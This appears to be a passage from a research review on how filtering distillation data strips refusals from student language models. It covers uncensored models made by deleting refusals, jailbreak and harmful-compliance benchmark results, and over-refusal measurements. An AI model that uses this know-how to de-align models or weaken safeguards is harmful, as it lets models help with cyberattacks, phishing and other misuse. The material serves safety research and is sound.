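Most distillation has only one filtered step, from a fixed teacher to a student, so it multiplies the odds only once. Some pipelines have more, such as DeepSeek's, which ran a correctness filter on answers from an earlier model, R1-Zero, before filtering the answers for its 800,000 examples. That extra round probably removed few refusals, since it too used mostly maths and code.

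### From the filtered data to the student

The formula describes the training data, but a student won't necessarily refuse at the rate its data does. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that each additional batch of safety examples improved safety less than the one before, while the model refused more and more harmless requests. Halving the refusals in a safety set might therefore do little harm if the set is large but a lot if it is small. A student can also retain refusals from earlier training, as the *WildTeaming* student may have done.

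Existing theory helps little with this gap. Russo bounds the difference in pass rate between an imperfect imitator and a perfect one, using the imitator's excess training loss over a whole answer. If the excess is 0.02, the pass rates differ by at most ten percentage points. But an excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 5 over an answer of 5,000 tokens, which pushes the bound above 100% and makes it useless. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) derives results for limited data and repeated rounds, but for linear regression, where each response is a number and refusal is impossible.

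The arithmetic also doesn't cover prompts unlike those in the training data. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on school maths problems made models more likely to call tools that didn't exist, even though the training data contained no tools. Ravikumar's explanation is that rewarding only correct answers teaches a general habit of always producing an answer. That experiment used reinforcement learning, which also penalises failed answers, so the same may not happen when a student imitates accepted ones. If it does, a maths filter could affect refusals on other kinds of prompts, which the formula doesn't account for.

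### Predictions

The arithmetic predicts how a student should differ if a builder switches a correctness or completion filter on and changes nothing else:

| Prompts in the training data | What the filter does to the data | Expected effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | Removes very few refusals | Little change in harmful compliance |
| Harmful requests that the teacher always refuses | Drops the prompts | Fewer refusals to learn from, but no new examples of compliance |
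| Borderline requests that the teacher sometimes refuses | Keeps only the compliant answers | A large rise in compliance on similar requests |

The last two rows apply only when the builder has a check that a compliant answer can pass. Such checks are rare for openly harmful requests. They are more likely to exist for borderline requests in coding and agent tasks, because tests can show that a program runs or a task is finished, whether or not it should have been done.

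If selection is the cause, stronger selection should also produce a larger effect. Drawing 16 answers per prompt should have a larger effect than drawing one, especially if the builder keeps one accepted answer per prompt. Using a judge that accepts justified refusals should remove most of the effect. If a student trained only on maths becomes less safe, it should become about as unsafe without the filter.

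## How released models compare

Released models show how students behave after training on filtered data, but developers rarely change only the filter between models. The clearest cases come from developers who remove refusals on purpose.

### Models trained without refusals

In 2023, the developer Eric Hartford released several "uncensored" chat models, including versions of WizardLM, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers. His post *Uncensored Models* explains that builders of open chat models at the time usually fine-tuned a base model, which has only learned to continue text, on instructions that ChatGPT had answered. Some of those answers were refusals, and a student model that imitates them learns when to refuse and how to word it. Hartford therefore deleted as many refusals and "biased" answers as he could find from WizardLM's data, then repeated the original training on the rest,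 starting from Meta's base model LLaMA-7B.

Hartford accepts that a public chatbot should resist requests for things like bomb-making instructions. He argues for uncensored models on the grounds that ChatGPT's refusals reflect American culture and one company's choices, and that other groups should be able to have their own models. He adds that refusals interfere with legitimate work, such as fiction with murderous characters, and that people should control the software on their own computers. Finally, he argues that developers who want to add their own rules need to start from a model without any.

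The refusal Hartford quotes from WizardLM's data supports part of his complaint. The request was a word puzzle about a spy who hides the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations, and the answer was a refusal to assist with espionage. But a reader asked in the comments how anyone could identify biased answers automatically, and whether deleting them would just introduce a different bias. Hartford's only test was to ask the new model for obscene insults, which ChatGPT refuses to write. He reports that the model was "much more compliant" but gives no measurements.

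Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and identified 11,598 uncensored models, about three-quarters of them compressed copies of other models. They sorted the training datasets into three types. "Toxic" datasets contain harmful content, "de-aligned" datasets have had refusals and similar material removed, and "censored" datasets are the remaining, ordinary ones. To check the labels, they drew 500 responses from each of ten sampled datasets, searched for 227 refusal phrases such as "adhere to ethical guidelines", and used GPT-4o to judge which responses were toxic.

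| Type of dataset | Datasets sampled | Refusals per 500 responses | Toxic responses per 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-aligned | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 7 | 58 | 15 |
| Toxic | 2 | 96.5 | 376 |

The zero is limited evidence because it comes from one dataset, and because Lin and colleagues took their 227 phrases from scripts that dataset builders had used to delete refusals. A dataset cleaned with such a script would score zero even if it still contained refusals worded differently. The average of 58 is more useful because it means that about 12% of responses in the ordinary datasets contained a refusal phrase, so a filter that rejects refusals would have many responses to remove. The de-aligned dataset also had almost no toxic content, so a student trained on it would see few harmful answers and would mainly lack examples of refusing.

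Lin and colleagues then asked 84 uncensored models and 22 censored ones 55 harmful questions. The uncensored models answered 69% of the questions without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the censored ones. Uncensored models made by training or fine-tuning did so for 78% of the questions, compared with 21% for the models they were built from. GPT-4o also rated their answers as more harmful, with an average of 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1.7.

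These results don't isolate the effect of removing refusals, because the fine-tuned group includes models trained on toxic data. Among all uncensored models with known training data, 454 were trained on toxic datasets and 183 on de-aligned ones. The *WildTeaming* run that removed refusals and added nothing is better evidence.

Hartford and *WildTeaming* both started from base models, where filtering should matter most. A base model has had little or no training in refusing harmful requests, so it has to learn to refuse mainly from the fine-tuning data. If a filter deletes the refusals from that data, the student has little else to learn them from. An instruct model has already been trained to follow instructions, and usually for safety, so it can keep whatever refusals the new training doesn't overwrite.

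Lin and colleagues describe a typical case, Nous-Capybara-7B, whose builders started from Mistral-7B, a base model with no safeguards, and used three datasets with the alignment content removed. Nothing in that process would have taught the model to refuse. However, some refusals survived in the *WildTeaming* student, which suggests that base models may already have some tendency to refuse.

### The OpenThoughts models

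A correctness filter on maths and code should make little difference to safety if the arithmetic is right. The OpenThoughts project offers a rough test because it released three generations of 7-billion-parameter students, and each generation relied less on checking answers than the one before.

Guha and colleagues tested all three on HarmBench's 400 text prompts and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. GPT-4o graded the HarmBench responses for harmfulness, and only those with the highest score, 5, counted as harmful. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they built their students from, and DeepSeek's own 7B student.

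| Model | Training examples | Teacher | Correctness filter | Harmful responses (HarmBench) | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | – | – | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800,000 | Mainly an unfinished R1 | On the reasoning data | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | R1 | On all but the science data | 36.8% | 4.4% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | R1 | On about 600,000 examples | 42.8% | 2.4% |
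| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | None | 55.5% | 5.6% |

OpenThinker3, the model with no correctness filter, was the least safe of the three. It should have been the safest if correctness filters were the main reason that distilled students lose their refusals. The six-point gap between the first two generations could be chance with only 400 prompts, but the gap of nearly 13 points between the second and third is too large for that. So a student can lose much of its safety without any correctness filter.

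This doesn't show that filtering is harmless, because the builders changed several other things at the same time:

- **Data size:** The third dataset is more than ten times as large as the first. More training on maths and code may push a student further from the way Qwen originally handled harmful requests.
- **Teacher:** Alibaba's QwQ-32B replaced R1 in the third generation, and it may have different habits.
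- **Questions:** The third dataset uses new sources, including organic chemistry textbooks, which might help a student give more detailed answers to dangerous chemistry questions.
- **Ability:** Scores on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 29% to 61% to 69% over the three generations. Because only the most harmful answers count, a more capable student can get a worse safety score without refusing any less often.

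A correctness filter could therefore have done some damage to the first model that these other changes hide. But that damage would have to be small compared with the damage everything else did to the third model.

Guha and colleagues suggest that OpenThinker3 is less safe partly because its training included no safety data. That plausibly explains why it is less safe than Qwen, but not why it is less safe than OpenThinker-7B, whose data also covered only maths, code, science and puzzles.

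The comparison with DeepSeek's student is more informative about safety data. According to Guha and colleagues, DeepSeek started from a base model specialised in maths, whereas the OpenThinkers started from an instruct model. DeepSeek also filtered its reasoning data for correctness. Both choices should have made its student more likely than the OpenThinkers to lose refusals, yet it gave fewer harmful answers than any of them. The most likely reason is that a fifth of DeepSeek's data was general data, which may have included some refusals. If so, the choice of prompts mattered more than the correctness filter.

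Guha and colleagues came close to running the experiment that would settle this. They trained new students on an unverified version of the first OpenThoughts dataset and compared them with the originals:

| Student | Average score, verified data | Average score, unverified data | Safety scores for the unverified student |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 41.9 | 45.0 | Not reported |
| OpenThinker-32B | 64.5 | 62.1 | Not reported |

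Checking answers lowered the smaller student's average score across maths, code and science benchmarks and raised the larger one's. HarmBench and XSTest results for the students trained on unverified answers would show directly whether the correctness filter had affected refusals. Together, the two tests take 650 prompts per model, far less work than training the students.

The same paper describes other pairs that would also control for dataset size. In one, the researchers trained two students on 16,000 code examples each. One set was a random sample. The other included Python answers only if they passed automatically generated tests, and also contained answers in other formats. The random sample gave slightly better results on all three coding benchmarks. In another pair, the researchers generated 63,200 answers to maths questions and trained on 31,600 of them, chosen either at random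 or from those a GPT model had approved. The random selection again did slightly better, averaging 41.6 against 40.0. The researchers reported only capability scores for these pairs.

Guha and colleagues also tried removing the maths questions that asked for proofs, which a check on the final number can't grade reliably. The 7B student's average fell from 41.9 to 39.4. The difficulty of checking an answer is therefore a poor guide to its value for training, and this could also be true of refusals.

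### Distilled models and the models they came from

Other researchers have compared R1's students with similar models that had not been through distillation. The cleanest comparison is in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested Llama-3.3-70B and the student that DeepSeek built from it, using three cybersecurity tests and AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies.

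*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six of R1's official students in Chinese. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller students, with up to 14 billion parameters, on six aspects of trustworthiness. It measured safety with HADES, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

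The table gives the main results as the percentage of unsafe responses. For the results from Zhou's and Kini's teams, this is 100 minus the published safety rate.

| Source | Student | Test | Comparison model | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen 7B | HarmBench | 14.5% | 30.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 70B | AirBench | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 70B | Help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% |
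| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 70B | Misuse of a code interpreter | 29.6% | 56.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 70B | Phishing conversations | 96.0% | 100% |
| Kini and colleagues | Several, up to 14B | HADES | About 20% | About 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average of six | Risky questions in Chinese | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The students were less safe in every row except the last. The size of the change ranges from under five points for help with cyberattacks to about 60 on HADES, so no single figure can describe the effect of distillation.

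In the Chinese result, harmful responses fell on average. Zhang and colleagues abbreviate the harm rate as HR. The result is easy to misread because in one passage they write HR where the figures appear to be rejection rates, but the table's caption and the rest of the text make clear that lower HR is better.

The harm rate fell in only four of the six pairs. It rose in the Qwen 14B and 32B pairs, where the comparison models had given no harmful responses. Nearly 60% of the average improvement comes from the smallest pair, in which a 1.5B maths model's harm rate fell from 15.8% to 7.1%. Distillation seems to have helped most where the original model did poorly on this test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's data taught the small maths model some safety knowledge, and that its Chinese examples helped the Llama models, which had seen little Chinese before.

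The students' headline harm rate fell even though they refused slightly less often. Their average rejection rate dropped from 60.7% to 59.4%, and the share of responses that the researchers rated as responsible, meaning that they offered positive guidance, dropped from 55.6% to 50.7%. On questions about discrimination, all six students refused less often than their comparison models. The Chinese study therefore supports the idea that students lose some refusals.

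The choice of comparison model is also a problem. Zhang and colleagues say that DeepSeek built its 7B student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but Guha and colleagues list the base version. For the 1.5B student, Zhang's team uses a maths model for comparison and Kini and colleagues use a general one. If a student began as a base model, it may never have had the refusals of the instruct model it is compared with. The gap would then show what the student failed to learn rather than what distillation erased. The Llama 70B pair doesn't have this problem, because both Zhou's and Zhang's teams trace the student to the same Llama-3.3 model.

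Distillation does not always reduce refusals. The Llama 70B student fully refused 4.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2.4% for Llama itself. When Zhou and colleagues asked the student about Harry Potter's criminal history, it replied that it had no access to internal company information.

Kini and colleagues found larger changes in both directions. Their distilled students refused 32% of harmless ethics questions, compared with 0.5% for the instruct models. When the prompt included examples of protecting personal information, the students leaked it in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for the instruct models. But the students declined 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, down from 25% for the instruct models. Removing teacher refusals from the distillation data could explain why the students declined fewer of these questions, but not why they refused more ethics questions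 or leaked less personal information.

The same audit includes a second group of students that Kini and colleagues classify under supervised fine-tuning but that count as distilled in the sense used here. One of them, s1.1, was trained on about 1,000 questions with R1's answers. These students declined 77% of the questions about later events. They also answered almost none correctly, so they may have been refusing by default. Students of the same teacher can evidently end up with very different refusal habits, which would be hard to explain only by what the filter removes.

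### How often the teacher refuses

A filter can remove refusals only if the teacher produces them. If R1 seldom refuses, its students could be unsafe because they copy it faithfully, and keeping every refusal in the training data would make little difference.

R1's refusal rate depends on the request. Zhou and colleagues rated its responses as safe on 51.6% of AirBench prompts and 49.6% of code-interpreter prompts, but on only 7.4% of requests for help with cyberattacks. On these three tests, a response counts as safe if it gives no useful help, even if it doesn't refuse, so R1's refusal rates may be lower than these figures. In the phishing test, R1 attempted an attack in all 200 conversations.

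In Chinese, R1 refuses more often. It declined about 68% of the risky questions, a figure calculated from the averages Zhang and colleagues give for the six students with and without R1. None of the students declined more than 63%. By contrast, Zhang's team cites a study by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 HarmBench prompts.

For phishing and cyberattacks, the teacher's own behaviour is therefore a sufficient explanation. R1 produced no safe phishing conversations for a filter to discard, and at most 28 refusals among its 377 responses about cyberattacks. The filter would matter more for AirBench and the Chinese questions. R1 refuses roughly half to two-thirds of those requests, and a filter that accepted only completed answers would discard the refusals and keep the rest. It would have this effect only if the distillation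 prompts included harmful requests and the filter's check let harmful answers pass.

Comparing the 70B student with both of its "parents" gives a rough idea of how much imitation can explain. These are the safety rates that Zhou and colleagues report, so higher is better:

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | R1 | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 7.4% | 22.3% |
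| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 49.6% | 43.2% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AirBench and the code-interpreter test, the Llama student distilled from R1 is about six points less safe than either Llama or R1. Copying the released R1 can't explain this, because a student that started as Llama and partly took on R1's behavior should score between the two. The actual student does so for cyberattacks, and it matches R1 on phishing.

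Filtering is one of at least three possible explanations for those six points. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when all the data is harmless, and Zhou's and Guha's teams both consider this a likely cause. The unfinished R1 that generated the training answers also probably refused less often than the released version.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that R1 and its student refuse only if they first consider in their reasoning whether the request is safe and conclude that it isn't, whereas an ordinary chat model usually refuses straight away. If the question of safety never comes up in the trace, the R1 models answer.

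Maths data could weaken refusals even without a filter. A trace that solves a geometry problem doesn't need to include any reasoning about whether the request is dangerous. A student trained on hundreds of thousands of such traces repeatedly practises going straight to the solution, and it learns this equally well from correct and incorrect traces. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the high harm rate of the unfiltered OpenThinker3.

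The students can still learn to refuse from suitable examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the six R1 students on a mixture of about 50,000 safety instructions and reasoning problems. The average rejection rate on the Chinese questions rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, close to R1's own rate, and the harm rate halved to 1.6%.

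## What controlled fine-tuning experiments show about refusals

Released students differ from the models they came from in too many ways to isolate the cause of a change in refusals. Controlled experiments fine-tune several students from the same model and vary only the training data. Some use data that contained no refusals even before filtering, to test the main alternative explanation, that fine-tuning may weaken refusals even when a filter removes none from the data.

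### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models on five ordinary datasets: everyday instructions with answers (Alpaca and Dolly), programming requests (Code-Alpaca), school maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Training used only 1,600 examples per model. The main runs used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

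The researchers ran each combination with three random seeds, which vary random parts of training such as the order of the examples. They then sent every model 288 harmful requests from HarmBench and the older AdvBench. A judge model counted a response as compliance if it gave substantive help, even partial help with a disclaimer.

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with two of the 288 requests (0.7%). After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it complied with 34–59%, depending on the seed. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, it complied with one request (0.3%) with each of the three seeds. When asked how to rob a bank, one Alpaca-trained student began a numbered plan, while the corresponding GSM8K student still refused.

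The table shows the range of harmful compliance over three seeds for one model from each of the five families tested:

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 34–58% | 36–43% | 0.3% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 25–26% | 25–32% | 23–34% | 2.8–3.5% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 64–68% | 46–52% | 77–92% | 22–25% | 23–28% |
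| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 10–18% | 14–15% | 4.5–5.9% | 1.7–4.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 19–29% | 29–48% | 7–12% | 24–36% | 0.3% |

Fine-tuning on maths and medical questions left most models about as safe as before. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which became much less safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K with every random seed.

GSM8K contains no refusals. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) describes each GSM8K solution as a chain of reasoning that ends in the final answer. Cao and colleagues don't count the refusals in the other datasets. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, so a few could be refusals. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's answers, so there were no teacher refusals for a filter to remove. Dolly damaged Llama about as much as Alpaca did.

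Whether the training data contains refusals therefore does not reliably predict whether a model that already refuses will keep doing so. A student can lose its refusals even when nobody has filtered any out of the data, and it can keep them while training on data that contains none, as Llama did on GSM8K.

The form of the requests may matter more. Like harmful requests, Alpaca's prompts ask for lists, explanations and plans, and the student practises starting its answer immediately. Maths word problems are much less like a request for a phishing email. Cao and colleagues leave the cause open, and OLMo's result shows that the distinction isn't reliable.

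Adding harmful prompts with suitable refusals to Alpaca might still prevent the damage, but a better filter would not, because Alpaca's builders never sent the teacher harmful requests.

Variation between random seeds could also easily hide a small effect of filtering. For the same model and dataset, the highest and lowest results across seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

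Refusals also weaken early in training. Among the runs that ended with clearly weaker refusals, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples, compared with 22 points at the end. The increase was larger when Cao and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. Llama's harmful compliance then ranged from 54% to 84% after training on the three instruction datasets. They did not test full-weight training on GSM8K, so Llama's good result on maths applies only to LoRA.

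### Maths training on a smaller model

Heimann and Jacob trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 GSM8K examples, again with LoRA, and tested it on 420 harmful prompts. The model refused 95.5% of them before training and 81.0% afterwards, on average over five seeds, or about 61 fewer prompts. The training data had never contained refusals, so no filter had removed any.

The model's refusal rate on 350 harmless prompts also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%, so part of the change was an improvement. Its maths accuracy rose from 58% to 68%.

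The two studies agree about Llama. Heimann and Jacob used the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on GSM8K but only 49.6% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The studies appear to disagree about Qwen, since Qwen3-8B was no more compliant after GSM8K than before, but they used Qwen models of different sizes and generations, and different tests. Nearly half of Heimann and Jacob's harmful prompts come from XSTest, which Cao and colleagues did not use to measure compliance. Heimann and Jacob also counted refusals, while Cao and colleagues counted compliance, so a response that neither refuses nor helps may lower the refusal rate without raising the compliance rate.

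Together, the results suggest that a little maths training is harmless for most chat models but harmful for some. That fits the arithmetic, which implies that a student trained only on maths could become less safe with or without a correctness filter. The results don't show how large the effect of a large distillation dataset would be, because GSM8K's solutions are short and 2,000 of them are far less training than the hundreds of thousands of long traces used for the R1 students.

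Heimann and Jacob then varied how much each token counts in training, which a filter can't affect. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally, so the final answers in GSM8K, which take up about 5% of the tokens, get about 5% of the weight. They trained new students on the same examples but gave half the weight to the final answers and half to the reasoning. These students refused 85.7% of harmful prompts, recovering about a third of the lost refusals, and their maths accuracy barely fell (67.4%, compared with 68.4%).

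The recovery was modest but occurred with all five seeds, and refusals of harmless prompts rose by about three points. Since the examples were identical, the difference must come from how strongly the student imitated each part of them. Imitating worked reasoning seems to cause some of the damage, consistent with the earlier suggestion that students of R1 learn to go straight to a solution.

### Distilling a teacher's refusals

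If losing teacher refusals makes students unsafe, training on those refusals should make them safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained three students on its unfiltered answers.

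The students were tested on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. Only four of those languages were in the training data. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (garbled or irrelevant). The jailbreak success rate, the share of prompts that produced an unsafe response, was 3.1% for o1-mini itself.

| Student | Before training | All of o1-mini's answers | Only its simple refusals |
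|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the answers raised the rate for every student, by up to 16.6 points. The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted in repeated runs, with rates of 18.8% to 21.6% for Gemma and 8.2% to 8.9% for Qwen. Llama's rate ranged from 11.7% to 13.9%, so its increase could be due to chance. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

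Some of the increase in unsafe responses may reflect better language skills. In Swahili and Javanese, the two test languages that were both low-resource and absent from the training data, Qwen's invalid responses fell after training and its unsafe responses rose by a similar amount. A model that can't write coherently in a language can't give useful criminal advice in it, so a gain in fluency can look like a loss of refusals. Better fluency can't explain the whole effect, because Gemma also became much less safe in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

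Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspected the more elaborate answers. They had Gemma-3-12B classify o1-mini's responses. It labelled 57% as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which were safe but discussed the dangerous subject at some length. The remaining 10% fitted neither description.

In one boundary response, to a question about whether Hitler had some good ideas, the teacher mentioned motorways and employment but condemned the regime and said its crimes outweighed any supposed benefits. The Gemma student answered the same question with a list of ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time. It seems to have learned the teacher's willingness to discuss the subject better than its judgement about how to discuss it.

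The researchers then trained new students on the simple refusals alone. All three were safer than the students trained on everything, as the last column of the table shows. Llama and Qwen were also safer than before any training, but Gemma was still less safe.

In the follow-up, discarding 43% of the teacher's answers produced better students, which is evidence against treating every discarded refusal as a loss. A filter that removed only the boundary responses might improve safety, while keeping everything the teacher wrote could give the student answers it is too weak to imitate well.

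But the follow-up can't show that nuance caused the damage. The students trained on simple refusals had about 16,000 examples instead of 28,000, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues report no control group trained on a random 16,000, so less training might explain the smaller damage. The researchers also removed the 10% of examples that fitted neither group. These included some answers that complied with harmful requests, and removing those alone could have reduced the damage.

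The study doesn't report repeated runs for the simple-refusal students. Their improvements over the full dataset, about 4 to 10 points, are larger than the usual spread between runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. For Llama, though, a low jailbreak rate may not mean more safe responses. In three of the four repeat runs on the full dataset, Llama's jailbreak rate fell slightly below its starting point, but its share of safe responses also fell, from 77% to about 71%, because more responses were invalid. The study doesn't break down the simple-refusal results this way.

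The labels also don't fit the usual definition of a refusal, because many boundary responses carefully answer a sensitive question rather than decline it. A phrase filter would probably keep the response about Hitler and delete a short "I can't help with that", and a completion filter might do the same. These filters would therefore tend to remove the simple refusals that appeared to help and keep the elaborate responses that appeared to hurt.

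### Wavering in safe traces

In a reasoning model, the fault can also be in the trace. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tried to make four reasoning models safer by training them on safe answers from R1. They combined 200 harmful questions from HarmBench with 20 jailbreak templates and used the ReasoningShield classifier to select responses whose trace and final answer both looked safe. They trained each student on 1,000 of these responses and 100 answers to harmless requests.

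The training helped less than expected. The researchers tested each student on 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and under two kinds of automated attack. The average attack success rate fell from 63% to 38% for the 7B Qwen student of R1 but barely changed for Qwen3-14B.

The researchers found five faults in R1's traces:

- The trace never recognises that the request is harmful.
- It considers carrying out the harmful request itself.
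- It rejects the harmful request but wavers over the framing, such as whether to play a character that the jailbreak prompt describes.
- It adds harmful details while explaining the danger.
- It reaches a decision that the final answer contradicts.

ReasoningShield, a filter designed to select safe responses, reduced most of these faults but raised the share of traces that wavered over the framing from 33% to 66%. In the selection formula, this means it multiplied their odds by about four. The share rose because wavering isn't harmful in itself, so the classifier let those traces through.

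Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the 7B student on three sets of 250 examples to test whether the wavering affected the attack success rate. The rate was 45% with the normal filtered set. Removing every fault except the wavering did not lower it, but removing the wavering as well lowered it to 21%.

The training sets in the boundary-refusal experiment were the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference in results. The sets may still have contained different kinds of prompts, since some jailbreak templates probably cause more wavering than others. The researchers also ran this comparison on only one model. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a response can end in a refusal and still be poor training data.

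Discarding all the faulty responses would be expensive. Only 6.6% of R1's original responses had none of the five faults, so a builder who wanted 1,000 clean examples would have to generate about 15,000. The researchers instead changed the instructions they gave R1. They told it to assess the risks first, refuse harmful requests immediately and not look for other ways to fulfil them. This produced far better training data:

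| Student | Before safety training | R1's usual safe answers | R1 with new instructions | Fixed refusal, empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 58.0% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 26.7% |

The figures are average attack success rates, so lower is better. The improvement came with some over-refusal. The 7B Qwen student refused 6.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts used for testing, up from 0.8% before safety training.

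In the last column, the answer to every harmful request was the same one-sentence apology, with no reasoning before it. This made no difference to the smallest Qwen student, helped two others moderately and almost eliminated successful attacks on Qwen3-14B. It also lowered Qwen3-14B's score on a coding benchmark from 64% to 26% and the 32B student's score on a maths test from 92% to 52%.

Short traces worked much better than empty ones. When GPT-4o wrote a brief assessment of the danger before refusing, the four students' attack success rates fell to between 1% and 13%, without comparable damage to their maths and coding. This fits Zhou and colleagues' observation that R1 and its student refuse only after considering safety in the trace, since an empty trace gives the student no example of that reasoning.

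A dataset builder deciding which of R1's refusals to keep cannot rely on the final sentence alone. Two responses may end with the same apology, one after a clear assessment and the other after several paragraphs of doubt about whether to comply.

### The refusal statement and its reasons

In ordinary chat responses, the visible text of many refusals consists of a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a rationale that explains why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part teaches the student to refuse by training students on the two parts separately and together.

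The students were base models, so prior instruction tuning could not confuse the results. Each trained on 1,024 examples from Alpaca and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. Another model edited the safe responses into three versions, one with only the statement, one with only the rationale, and one with both, keeping the wording otherwise as close as possible.

| Model | Safe responses in training | Harmful requests carried out (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest / OKTest) |
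|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and rationale | 2% / 2% | 39% / 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 3% / 2% | 48% / 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale only | 2% / 6% | 71% / 60% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement and rationale | 1% / 0% | 49% / 55% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement only | 5% / 1% | 56% / 53% |
| Mistral-7B | Rationale only | 4% / 6% | 75% / 77% |

Students that learned only the rationales answered far more harmless requests, but they also complied slightly more often with plain harmful ones, mostly on MaliciousInstruct. Against jailbreaks, they did about as well as students trained on the full refusals. For Llama, harmful compliance averaged 20% over four jailbreak-style benchmarks, compared with 21% after training on the full refusals and 25% after training on the statement alone.

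More specific reasons led the student to answer even more harmless prompts. The Llama student answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the rationale named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, and 66% when the rationale was only that "this kind of behavior" was illegal. With the specific rationale, it also carried out slightly more of the harmful requests, 4–5% instead of 2–3%.

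Repetition appears to cause much of the over-refusal. When Kim and Kim put the neutral phrase "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the Llama student answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts, not much better than with an apology. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one fixed wording raised the share answered from 39% to 55%.

Another test added the refusal statement only to training examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "money", the student answered 36% of harmless questions about money, down from 60%. Its answers to questions containing the other chosen words changed much less. About 51 examples were enough to produce this effect, so a small number of identical refusals can teach the student to react to a word instead of the request.

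These results suggest that builders who use phrase lists to reduce over-refusal could delete only the stock statement and keep the reasons, rather than delete the whole response. A correctness filter on maths or code would still reject what remained, because an explanation of why password theft is illegal contains no working program.

Kim and Kim varied only the form of the safe response. Safe responses made up 20% of every student's examples, four times the share that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes as often sufficient. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a student would behave if a filter had removed both the statements and the reasons.

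### Training with and without refusals

A direct test would train two students on one teacher's answers to a set of prompts that included harmful requests. One student would train on all the answers and the other on the same data without the refusals, with the amount of training held equal. A search found no such experiment, although several come close.

The closest experiment to a controlled test is the *WildTeaming* comparison, which trained students with and without refusals. But the dataset came from several sources instead of a single teacher, and the phrase filter that removed refusals also removed some harmful answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing refusals.

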